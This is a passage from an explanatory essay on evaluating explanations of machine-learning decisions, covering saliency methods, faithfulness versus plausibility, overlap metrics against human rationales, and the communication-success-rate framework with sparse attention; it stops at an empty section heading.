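# Judging explanations of AI decisions by how well they communicate to a layperson

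## Model explanations and the people who receive them

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Most current models are hard to interpret directly. A neural network turns a text or a picture into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and nobody can see the reason for an output just by looking at those numbers. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such models, but they agree much less about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The problem is worse when the recipient has no technical training, as is the case for most patients and loan applicants.

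For example, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a film review whose writer wonders, fifteen minutes into the film, whether to leave, sleep or keep watching, and ends up calling it "a waste of time". A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gives the review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and so labels it negative. A heatmap accompanies the label, showing the review's words on a coloured background that is darker where a word supposedly counted for more, and "waste" stands out. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about machine learning receives the label and the heatmap. The classifier is the explained model, the method that coloured the words is the explainer, and the reader is the lay recipient (papers also say layperson, listener, student or explainee). How could anyone check whether the heatmap helped this reader?

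### Where the colours come from

The heatmap is a saliency map, which shows how much each word of a text or pixel of an image counted towards a decision. "Counted towards" has several possible meanings, and different explainers compute different ones.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the model's output is to a very small change in each part of the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes this for photographs. If $S_c(I)$ is the score that the model gives to class $c$ on image $I$, then near a particular image $I_0$ the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where the weights $w$ are the derivative of $S_c$ at $I_0$. A slight change to a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, would change the score a lot, so that pixel appears bright in the resulting map. For text,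 the same calculation uses the numbers that represent each word.

Erasure methods remove something, such as a word, and measure how the model's output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) defines a word's importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. The word "waste" had an average score of about 4.6 across the test sentences containing it in the most accurate of the paper's three networks, and 2.3 in the least accurate. A negative score means the model does better without the word, as happened with "best" in a review advising that "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" is to expect little of it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies the same idea to images by covering parts of them.

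Attention methods display weights that the network already computes. Many text classifiers give each word a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and base the prediction on the weighted average of the words' internal representations. An attention map colours each word by its weight.

These methods can disagree about the same prediction. On a standard collection of film reviews, Jain and Wallace compared how attention and gradient ranked the words, using a correlation on which 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation was 0.37 between attention and gradient, and about 0.3 between attention and erasure. For the "waste of time" review, they also found a very different set of attention weights, concentrated on the word "was", that left the score at 0.01. A reader shown those weights would conclude that "was" caused the low score.

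*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the network that computes them, then searched for a new set for each review. Training a single model that attends to other words and still makes the same predictions on all the reviews is much harder. The 2019 paper's attempt did produce some alternative weights, though, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes this as a sign that attention is not always a faithful explanation. The objection considerably weakens the "was" example but doesn't address the low correlations. Gradients and erasure are imperfect measures too, however, so a low correlation doesn't show which map is wrong.

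A layperson may misread colours even when they correctly show how important each word was to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. They coloured the sentences at random to separate the effect of colour from the effect of everything else. Word length, sentence length and the emotional charge of a word all shifted the ratings, even though the colour showed the importance directly. Short words tended to get lower ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the colours of adjacent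 words also affect how important a word seems, so how important "waste" looks in "a waste of" may depend partly on the shades of "a" and "of".

### What people mark

A person asked why the review is negative will also point to words in it. A human rationale is the set of words or image regions that a person marks as the reason for a label. Annotators have marked rationales for text classification since at least 2007, when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko published *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, which used film reviews. They instructed annotators to highlight the words and phrases in a negative review that would tell someone not to see the film, and gave "don't go see this movie" as one example.

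Zaidan and colleagues wanted to use the marks to train a classifier. One that learned from both the marks and the labels reached 92.2% accuracy, against 88.5% for one that learned from the labels alone. Later researchers also used the marks to evaluate explanations. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales, including film reviews. Among other measures, they proposed an overlap score for how closely an explainer's highlights match the human ones.

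The annotators in 2007 were explaining the review and had no classifier in front of them, so their marks don't show what any classifier did. They also often marked different passages. Of two paid students, one highlighted about 5 passages per review and the other about 10, and only 42% of the second student's passages overlapped with anything the first had marked. Some of that gap comes from the guidelines, which told annotators that they need not mark everything. But in a few cases, such as "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", one annotator marked a phrase as a reason to call the review positive and another marked part of the same phrase as a reason to call it negative.

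### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the model's decision, and plausible to the extent that it looks reasonable to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often fail to distinguish the two.

An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) shows how much a convincing explanation can differ from a faithful one. The experimenters trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. For a correctly classified wolf in the snow, a saliency map could highlight the ears and muzzle. Most people would accept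 that map at once, because they would recognise a wolf the same way, but it would misrepresent the basis for the prediction. A faithful map would highlight the snow, even though this would look like a malfunction.

The maps in the actual experiment came from LIME, a method that alters an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The experimenters showed 27 people ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25. An explanation that marks the "wrong" thing can therefore be very useful. However, the participants saw the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from the second look. They were also all graduate students who had taken a machine-learning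 course, so the experiment doesn't show whether a layperson would have drawn the same lesson from a patch of highlighted snow.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and takes its explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would have no reason to doubt it. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

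Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, they remove the highlighted words and record how far the model's confidence in its prediction drops: $m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$, where $x$ is the text, $r$ the highlighted part and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability that the model gives to the class $j$ it originally predicted. If deleting "waste" from the film review hardly changes the model's confidence, the heatmap should not have highlighted it. For sufficiency, they check whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the model to reach its original prediction. Both are indirect measures of faithfulness. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a text with words removed may be unlike anything the model normally handles, and a drop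 in confidence may partly reflect that.

### Tests with people and without them

None of this yet involves the lay recipient. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) thought the field was relying on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. They proposed three levels of evaluation, from most to least demanding, and many later evaluations follow this scheme.

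| Level | Who takes part | What they do | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job in question, such as doctors | The real task or a part of it, such as diagnosis | There is a concrete application in mind |
| Human-grounded | People in general, including laypeople | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | The aim is to test the general quality of an explanation |
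| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure stands in for explanation quality | Tests with people have already validated the kind of model, or such tests would be premature or unethical |

At the top level, Doshi-Velez and Kim want a comparison with explanations that humans produce, to see how much those help other people do the same task. At the bottom level, the condition in the last column matters most. A formal measure, such as an overlap score or a comprehensiveness score, is only as good as the evidence that it tracks something people get out of an explanation.

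Most papers on explainable AI don't report testing explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers by searching for keywords about explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Such a broad search probably included papers that never aimed to explain anything to people, so the share among papers that claim to help people must be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to be acceptable. Meanwhile, researchers have proposed a growing number of formal measures. In a review included in *Explainability in Focus*, a research seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth found nearly 250 different properties proposed for evaluating explanations across 160 publications.

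Two of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested for the middle level have become the standard ways to test what a recipient has understood. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, even when the model is wrong. Someone who has understood the classifier should therefore answer "wolf" when shown a husky in the snow. In counterfactual simulation, as they first described it, the person receives an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

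In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the counterfactual task so that the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the model's output for the edited version. From here on, "counterfactual task" refers to this version. It is easier to run with many people because participants don't have to invent an edit. Both tasks measure simulatability, which is how well a recipient can predict the model's outputs.

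Forward simulation looks almost too easy on the film review. If the label is hidden and the heatmap shows "waste" in the darkest shade, nearly anyone will guess "negative", and they might have guessed it from the review alone. Some explanations even print the model's predicted probability, a fault known as leakage because it gives away the answer without showing how the model reached it. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another, and they also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanation. The counterfactual task is harder to pass by luck. For example, people might be asked whether the classifier still predicts "negative" when "what a waste of time" becomes "what a way to spend time" but the complaints about the first fifteen minutes remain. Knowing that the model relies heavily on "waste" gives them grounds for a prediction, whereas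 merely agreeing that the review is negative does not.

### What makes an explanation good

People who evaluate explanations disagree about what they are trying to measure. Some measure how closely an explanation resembles what a person would say, partly because one set of human rationales can be used to score any number of explainers without recruiting anyone again. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI gives a more principled reason in the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues, where he describes an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. That seems reasonable if the recipient wants to know whether a film is bad, but much less so if they want to know whether to rely on the classifier. A good argument that an animal is a wolf would hide the classifier's reliance on snow in the picture. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations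 with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, on the grounds that being convincing may serve the explainer's own ends.

Others hold that an explanation has to be true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg defend this view most firmly, but they concede that no explanation passes a strict test, because every explanation simplifies and so departs somewhere from what the model does. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful. Another difficulty is that a perfectly faithful saliency map can still leave its reader with a false belief, as happened with the crowdworkers who misjudged short words.

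Treviso and Martins (2020) take the remaining position in *The Explanation Game*, where they treat explanation as communication with a layperson. They count how often the recipient, given the explanation, names the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg offer a counterexample to judging explanations by how well their users perform. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions even though every explanation was false.

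This is a strong objection to scoring an explanation by the quality of the user's decisions. It is weaker against counterfactual simulation, because random content words would not help anyone predict what the model does after an edit. Asking recipients whether they understood does not solve the problem either. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding separately to identify people who are confident but mistaken.

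Sun regards faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the recipient as complementary and would evaluate all three. That is sensible advice, but the three do conflict, and it doesn't say what to do when that happens. In Sun's comparison of several kinds of highlighting, highlights that link whole phrases to each other did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness. The choice of the best explainer can therefore depend on which of the two the evaluator cares about more.

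## The view that an explanation should mark what people would mark

On this view, a good explanation marks the evidence a person would have picked. If people call a film review negative because of the words "waste of time", the heatmap should highlight those words, and if they recognise a wolf by its face, the saliency map should highlight the face. For a photograph, an overlap score usually compares the map with an outline or box someone has drawn around an object.

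### Why researchers compare maps with human marks

Overlap scores need no new participants, and they are repeatable, so two laboratories that score the same explainer in the same way should get the same result. They can also be used on a far larger scale than most studies with people. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) compared explainers on about 40,000 everyday photographs. This took about 116,000 maps per explainer, and no one needed to view them. The standard still comes from human judgement, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model's outputs.

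Overlap can also reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and sorted its predictions by how far each saliency map overlapped with an outline of the lesion. The classifier had a respectable balanced accuracy of 82%, but in some of the correct predictions with low overlap, the map highlighted artefacts in the photograph instead of the lesion. These artefacts occurred only in the benign images, so the classifier could use them to get the right answer on this dataset but would fail in a clinic where they also appeared next to cancers. A dermatologist who explored the sorted images for half an hour tolerated a few such cases, but after seeing how many there were said "I would discard the model." This was one expert in one session, but accuracy alone would not have revealed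 the problem, and someone looking through images at random could easily have missed how common it was.

### How the scores work

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the simplest score for images. The experimenter names an object in the photograph and finds the brightest point of the explainer's map for that object. The point is a hit if it lies on the object (their version allowed a margin of 15 pixels) and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of points that are hits, calculated for each category of object and then averaged over the categories.

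It is quite easy to do well at this game because photographers tend to put things in the middle. On one standard collection, always pointing at the centre of the photograph hit the object 69.5% of the time. Gradient maps scored 76% to 79%, depending on the network, and another explainer scored slightly below the centre baseline on one network. On harder photographs, with a small object and at least one distracting object, the baseline was 42.6% and gradient maps scored about 60%. A score of 75% is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also objects that the game measures only precision, and adds a version in which a map that stays below a set brightness counts as not pointing at anything.

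Intersection over union takes the whole highlighted area into account. If $S$ is the set of pixels or words that the map highlights and $G$ the set that people marked, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}.$$

An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical. Most maps are continuous, so the experimenter must first choose a threshold above which a pixel or word counts as highlighted.

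Weakly supervised localisation turns a heatmap into a box. "Weakly supervised" means that the network was trained only on labels for whole images, without boxes. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) kept the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The box counts as correct if its IoU with the box drawn by a person exceeds 0.5. This test suits their goal of locating objects without box annotations very well, but it is less obviously suited to judging explanations.

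These image scores can also rank the same explainers differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method on one network. The version that highlights only the most distinctive part of an object scored higher on the pointing game (85.1% vs. 79.3%), but its boxes were wrong more often (57.0% vs. 38.7%).

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed a set of measures in *ERASER* that later papers still use. Suppose a person marked the five words "what a waste of time" in the film review, and the heatmap highlights four words: "a", "waste", "time" and, from earlier in the review, "sleep". Three words coincide, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75 and recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Token F1 combines the two:

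$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

Between them, the person and the heatmap picked six different words, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.50.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require choosing a threshold. It measures precision and recall for the darkest word alone, then for the two darkest, and so on, and the score is the area under the curve through these values. The score is 1 if every word the person marked is darker than every word they left unmarked. Shuffled colours score about the fraction of words the person marked.

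DeYoung and colleagues also defined an "IOU F1", a name now used for at least three different calculations. Theirs counts a highlighted passage as a match if its IoU with a human passage exceeds 0.5, then computes F1 from the matches. The heatmap's passages "a waste" and "time" overlap too little with "what a waste of time", so the heatmap scores 0. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses the name for plain IoU, which gives 0.50. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which equals token F1 and gives 0.67. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

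The threshold for highlighting can matter just as much. Talukdar and colleagues count every word at or above the median as highlighted, so at least half the words in a post are highlighted. If people marked one word in ten, even an ideal map could not score above 0.2.

### What the scores take for granted

Blaming the explainer for a low score assumes that the model uses the features people use and that the human marks are the single correct answer. If a high score is treated as good news for laypeople, the assumption is that they learn something from a map that resembles human marks.

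The assumption about shared features already failed for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, and it is even harder to defend when the model makes a mistake. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf, the image contains no wolf for anyone to have drawn a box around. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, computed their overlap scores only on correctly classified images, since the boxes belong to the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that human marks bring in people's ideas of what the model *should* do, while an explanation ought to work for incorrect predictions too. The scores are therefore least useful for wrong decisions, which a loan applicant or patient has most reason to want explained.

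A heatmap that highlights "waste" gives the reader little new information, because it mostly confirms what they would have guessed. Nguyen and colleagues found that a heatmap's overlap with what people would mark correlated only poorly with how much it helped people.

### When the annotators disagree

The assumption of a single correct answer is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask several people to mark the same text. Suppose a second person marks "a waste of time" and "sleep" in the film review. Against those marks, the same heatmap has a token F1 of 0.89 instead of 0.67, though neither the classifier nor the explainer has changed.

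DeYoung and colleagues report high agreement on film reviews, with an average F1 of 0.80. But they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which raises the figure. Muscato and colleagues studied hate speech, where people disagree more. They measured the IoU between annotators directly and got 0.67 for Portuguese comments that two experts had marked, but only 0.35 for English posts with three annotators each. An explainer that scores 0.35 against one of the English annotators matches that annotator about as well as another person would.

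Most evaluations take a majority vote on each word, which hides such disagreement. One of the English posts insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and didn't mark the word "idiot", while the third marked "idiot" and called the post merely offensive. The vote removes "idiot" from the human rationale, so a map that highlights it loses precision, even though it is a reasonable word to highlight.

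Muscato and colleagues call measures that need a fixed set of words, such as token F1, hard metrics. Their soft alternative gives each word a value that reflects how many annotators marked it ("idiot" would get a third) and uses AUPRC to compare these values with the map. The choice of metric can change which model scores better. On the English posts, a model trained on the majority's marks had an IoU F1 of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75. When they trained it on every word that any annotator had marked, the IoU F1 rose to 0.50 and the AUPRC fell to 0.24. Across about ten versions of the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01. With so few versions, the true correlation could be much higher, but a ranking on one measure may not hold on the other.

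Soft metrics preserve more of what the annotators marked, but they need several annotators per text, who are often scarce. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how removing parts of a language model affects its explanations. Its four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset, including three that all four marked, and they agreed poorly on most of the datasets. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends accepting several valid explanations, rather than a single reference, when a task is ambiguous or subjective. That seems right where the disagreement is genuine, though some of it will be due to carelessness.

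### Why a low score is ambiguous

Even when annotators agree perfectly, a low score may mean either that the map is wrong about the model or that it accurately shows a model that doesn't reason as people do.

Some models in *ERASER* have two parts. The first selects words from the text, and the second sees only those words and predicts the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard the selected words as faithful by construction, though this leaves open why the first part chose them. On film reviews, one such model predicted the labels very well (F1 of 0.92), but its selected words matched the human marks poorly (token F1 of 0.32). The low token F1 can't mean that the explanation misreported which words the second part used.

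For explainers that assign a shade to every word, the two kinds of score even put the methods in opposite orders on the film reviews:

| Explainer | AUPRC (overlap with people) | Comprehensiveness (effect on the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Random shades | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Attention scores best on overlap, where LIME is barely better than chance, yet LIME scores best on comprehensiveness. The difference between attention and gradient is small on both measures, but LIME's reversal is hard to dismiss.

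A model that uses different parts of a photograph from those people marked may be relying on a bad shortcut or on good evidence. Zhang and colleagues' network pointed at the tap when the object was a sink, since the two usually appear together. Boggust and colleagues found a classifier that recognised an electric locomotive partly by the tracks around it. Some of the melanoma maps covered both the lesion and the skin around it, and the dermatologist found these especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge. Low scores can also be the annotators' fault. A researcher who used the same method on beer reviews traced some of them to incomplete or incorrect annotations.

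This is a problem for the strongest argument for overlap. Boggust and colleagues concluded from a low score that the skin classifier was bad, which required trusting the saliency maps, though they explicitly set aside the question of whether such maps are faithful. Concluding instead that the *explainer* is bad requires trusting that the model relies on the right features. Both uses are legitimate, but the same low score can't support both conclusions at once.

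*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a second test, which checks whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. If they matter but lie outside the human box, the classifier has probably learned something effective and counterintuitive. If they don't matter, the map is more likely to be at fault. This mostly resolves the ambiguity, but only as well as the second test measures faithfulness, and the overlap score is no longer enough by itself. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the misses, which the pointing game counts as failures, may be the most insightful cases.

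A high score also doesn't show that a map contains information about the classifier's decision. Nguyen and colleagues included in their study a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without consulting the classifier. Such a program could do well on all three image scores.

### The reply that overlap measures only plausibility

Defenders of overlap scores can accept nearly all of this. DeYoung and colleagues say that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and doesn't establish what the model relied on, so they added separate measures of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also classes the localisation scores as measures of plausibility. If that is what the scores measure, a low score for the snow map is correct, because snow is a strange reason to call something a wolf. Plausibility can also matter in its own right.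 Talukdar and colleagues use overlap to check whether explanations of hate-speech decisions look equally reasonable for posts about different groups, since moderators may rely on those explanations in borderline cases.

I think the reply works against the charge that overlap scores fail to measure faithfulness, but it gives up a lot.

A score that measures only plausibility can't show that one explainer is generally better than another. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the implausible explanations are the useful ones. That is too strong as a rule, since an implausible explanation may be wrong, but it fits the snow and skin artefact examples.

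Overlap is also a rough measure of plausibility. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether saliency maps were well aligned with objects in photographs. People accepted maps that spilled over the edges of an object more readily than maps that covered too little of it. IoU does not reflect this difference. A map that covers the whole object plus an equal area of background scores 0.5, and so does a map that covers half the object and nothing else. The style of display, such as a heatmap or a plain outline, also affected people's judgements, and no overlap score accounts for that.

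*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* raises the more basic objection that people who receive an explanation of an AI decision want to understand how the model reached it. They don't want to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is.

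## The view that an explanation is a message to a layperson

Treviso and Martins judge an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. If a few words from a film review let someone who hasn't read the review name the classifier's decision, the explanation has worked, whether or not an annotator would have marked the same words. Computing an overlap score, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to read the explanation.

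### Classifier, explainer and layperson

The classifier $C$ takes an input $x$ and produces a decision, $\hat{y} = C(x)$. The explainer $E$ takes the input, the decision, and sometimes the classifier's internal numbers $h$, and produces a message $m$. The layperson $L$ reads the message and guesses the decision, $\tilde{y} = L(m)$. Communication succeeds when the guess matches the decision. The explainer and the layperson can each be a person or a program. Treviso and Martins ran some tests with people, but in most of their experiments the layperson was a program (a machine recipient).

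This is forward simulation, except that the recipient of a message about a film review never sees the review, so they can't ignore the explanation and guess the decision from the review.

### The signalling game behind it

The framework draws on signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's example, in which a sexton knows whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and must decide whether to go home, warn that the soldiers are coming by land or warn that they are coming by sea. In such a game, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains, the sender's rule assigns a sign to each state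 of the world, and the receiver's rule assigns an act to each sign. Both players do well if the act suits the state. For Treviso and Martins, the state is the classifier's decision, the sign is the message, and the act is naming a decision.

One of the framework's problems already visible in Lewis's game is that the signs are arbitrary. *Convention for One* (2026) points out that in the simplest version, with two states and two signals, either signal can stand for either state as long as both players use the same assignment. Two lanterns could just as well have meant "by land". The arbitrariness was harmless for Revere, who knew the code, but the recipient of an explanation has agreed to no code other than ordinary language.

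Planer and Godfrey-Smith also describe an outcome in which the sender always sends the same sign and the receiver always takes whichever act works best overall. This outcome is stable because neither can do better by changing alone, but the sign carries no information. Likewise, if an explainer sent the word "film" for every review, the recipient would always guess the more common decision and would often be right. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the recipient would succeed without a useful message.

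The most serious problem is that a recipient may be able to name a decision without knowing how the classifier reached it, just as Revere learns from the lanterns which way the soldiers are coming but not why. Treviso and Martins partly address this by requiring the explainer to use words from the input, and they describe successful communication as a criterion of plausibility, not of faithfulness. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sets a harder task that is closer to what most people mean by understanding a decision. The receiver must reconstruct the rule behind a set of labelled examples, and that rule must also work on new items.

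### The communication success rate

The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of cases in which the recipient's guess matches the classifier's decision. For $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they don't. Five of the reviews that Treviso and Martins print as examples show how this works. The explainer sent the five words to which the classifier gave the most attention.

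| Review of | True label | Classifier's decision | Message | Recipient's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A documentary on Mardi Gras beads | Positive | Positive | excellent, great, couldn, gives, besides | Positive |
| The series *Barnaby Jones* | Negative | Negative | strangely, miscast, wished, badly, excellent | Negative |
| The comedy *Nothing* | Positive | Positive | funniest, worth, great, catchy, wrong | Positive |
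| *The Pallbearer* | Negative | Positive | slow, brilliant, nothing, recommended, good | Positive |
| A post-apocalyptic western | Positive | Positive | great, waste, great, good, grade | Negative |

The recipient's guess matches the classifier's decision for every review except the western, so the CSR is 4/5 = 0.8. *The Pallbearer* counts as a success even though the classifier and the recipient were both wrong about the review, because the recipient's task is to recover what the classifier decided. The classifier's accuracy is also 0.8, since its only error was on *The Pallbearer*. The recipient's accuracy against the true labels is 0.6, because it got both *The Pallbearer* and the western wrong. Treviso and Martins report the recipient's accuracy next to the CSR, and the two can differ only because the classifier makes mistakes.

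### Why the message is short and the recipient weak

Treviso and Martins restrict the message to a bag of words, a set of words from the input without their order. Planer and Godfrey-Smith would class this as a composite sign, a sign with parts whose order makes no difference to the receiver. The restriction keeps messages simple but can destroy their meaning. The review of *The Pallbearer* calls the film "nothing brilliant" and "not a highly recommended movie", but the message contains only "brilliant" and "recommended" from these phrases, which read as praise on their own. The word "waste" in the last message comes from a promise that "you won't waste your time". A heatmap over the full text would have kept these phrases together.

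The machine recipient is deliberately weak too. It is a linear model that learns a weight for each word under each possible decision, then adds up the weights of the words it receives. Treviso and Martins reason that a more powerful recipient could do well even with bad explanations, whereas a simple one encourages simple and informative messages. They train a separate recipient for each explainer, using that explainer's messages and the classifier's decisions. The recipient therefore learns what the words indicate from this training, whereas a person would already know English.

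Although weak, a linear model of this kind labels 89.0% of reviews correctly when given the full text of reviews from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews averaging 280 words. The classifier, a recurrent network with attention, labels 91.8% correctly. An explainer could therefore forward the whole review and leave the recipient to classify it. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins also limit the message to ten words for IMDB and between four and ten for the other datasets.

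### How explainers choose the words

Treviso and Martins classify explainers by how they interact with the classifier. They borrow this scheme from a classification of older statistical methods for deciding which variables to keep in a model.

A wrapper, such as LIME or erasure, queries the classifier repeatedly with altered inputs. A filter scores every word once, for example by gradient or ordinary attention, and sends the highest scorers, such as the top ten. An embedded explainer selects words within the classifier itself, so the selection also influences the decision. Treviso and Martins expect embedded explainers to be more faithful for this reason.

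Ordinary attention cannot select words in this way because it gives every word some weight. It uses a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so neither is any weight, as *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) notes. Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed an alternative, sparsemax, in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It finds the list of non-negative weights adding up to one that is closest to the original scores. In practice this means subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing any negative result with zero:

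$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0), \qquad \tau = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)}\right) - 1}{k},$$

where $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ are the scores from highest to lowest and $k$ is the number of words that keep some weight. To find $k$, take the largest number for which $1 + k z_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores.

Suppose the three highest scores a classifier gives to words in "what a waste of time" are 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5. For two words, $1 + 2 \times 1.4 = 3.8$, which exceeds $2.0 + 1.4 = 3.4$. For three words, $1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, which is less than $2.0 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 3.9$, so $k = 2$. The threshold is then $(3.4 - 1)/2 = 1.2$.

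| Word | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| time | 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| what | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| of | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0 |

With softmax, the experimenter must choose where to cut the list, whereas with sparsemax the message is all the words with non-zero weight, so its length varies with the input. Treviso and Martins also tested 1.5-entmax, from *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which lies between softmax and sparsemax. On IMDB, 1.5-entmax kept an average of 28 words per review, compared with 13 for sparsemax.

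Earlier embedded explainers, called rationalizers, have the same two-part design as some of the models in *ERASER*. They draw the words at random from probabilities that the network learns. The random draw complicates training because small changes in the probabilities don't produce smooth changes in the output. Sparsemax avoids this difficulty, so ordinary gradient-based training works.

However, the claim that sparse attention is faithful "by construction" needs a qualification. In these classifiers, attention acts on internal representations of the words, and each representation also reflects the surrounding words. A word with zero weight can therefore still affect the decision through its neighbours' representations. Rationalizers give a firmer guarantee because they pass only the selected words to the part that makes the decision.

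Sparse attention has since worked in more modern networks too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a language model with a billion parameters kept only about 0.4% of its attention links active and predicted text about as well as before. But such a model has many layers of attention, and a link between two positions in one layer is much harder for a layperson to use than a list of words.

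### What the machine recipients could recover

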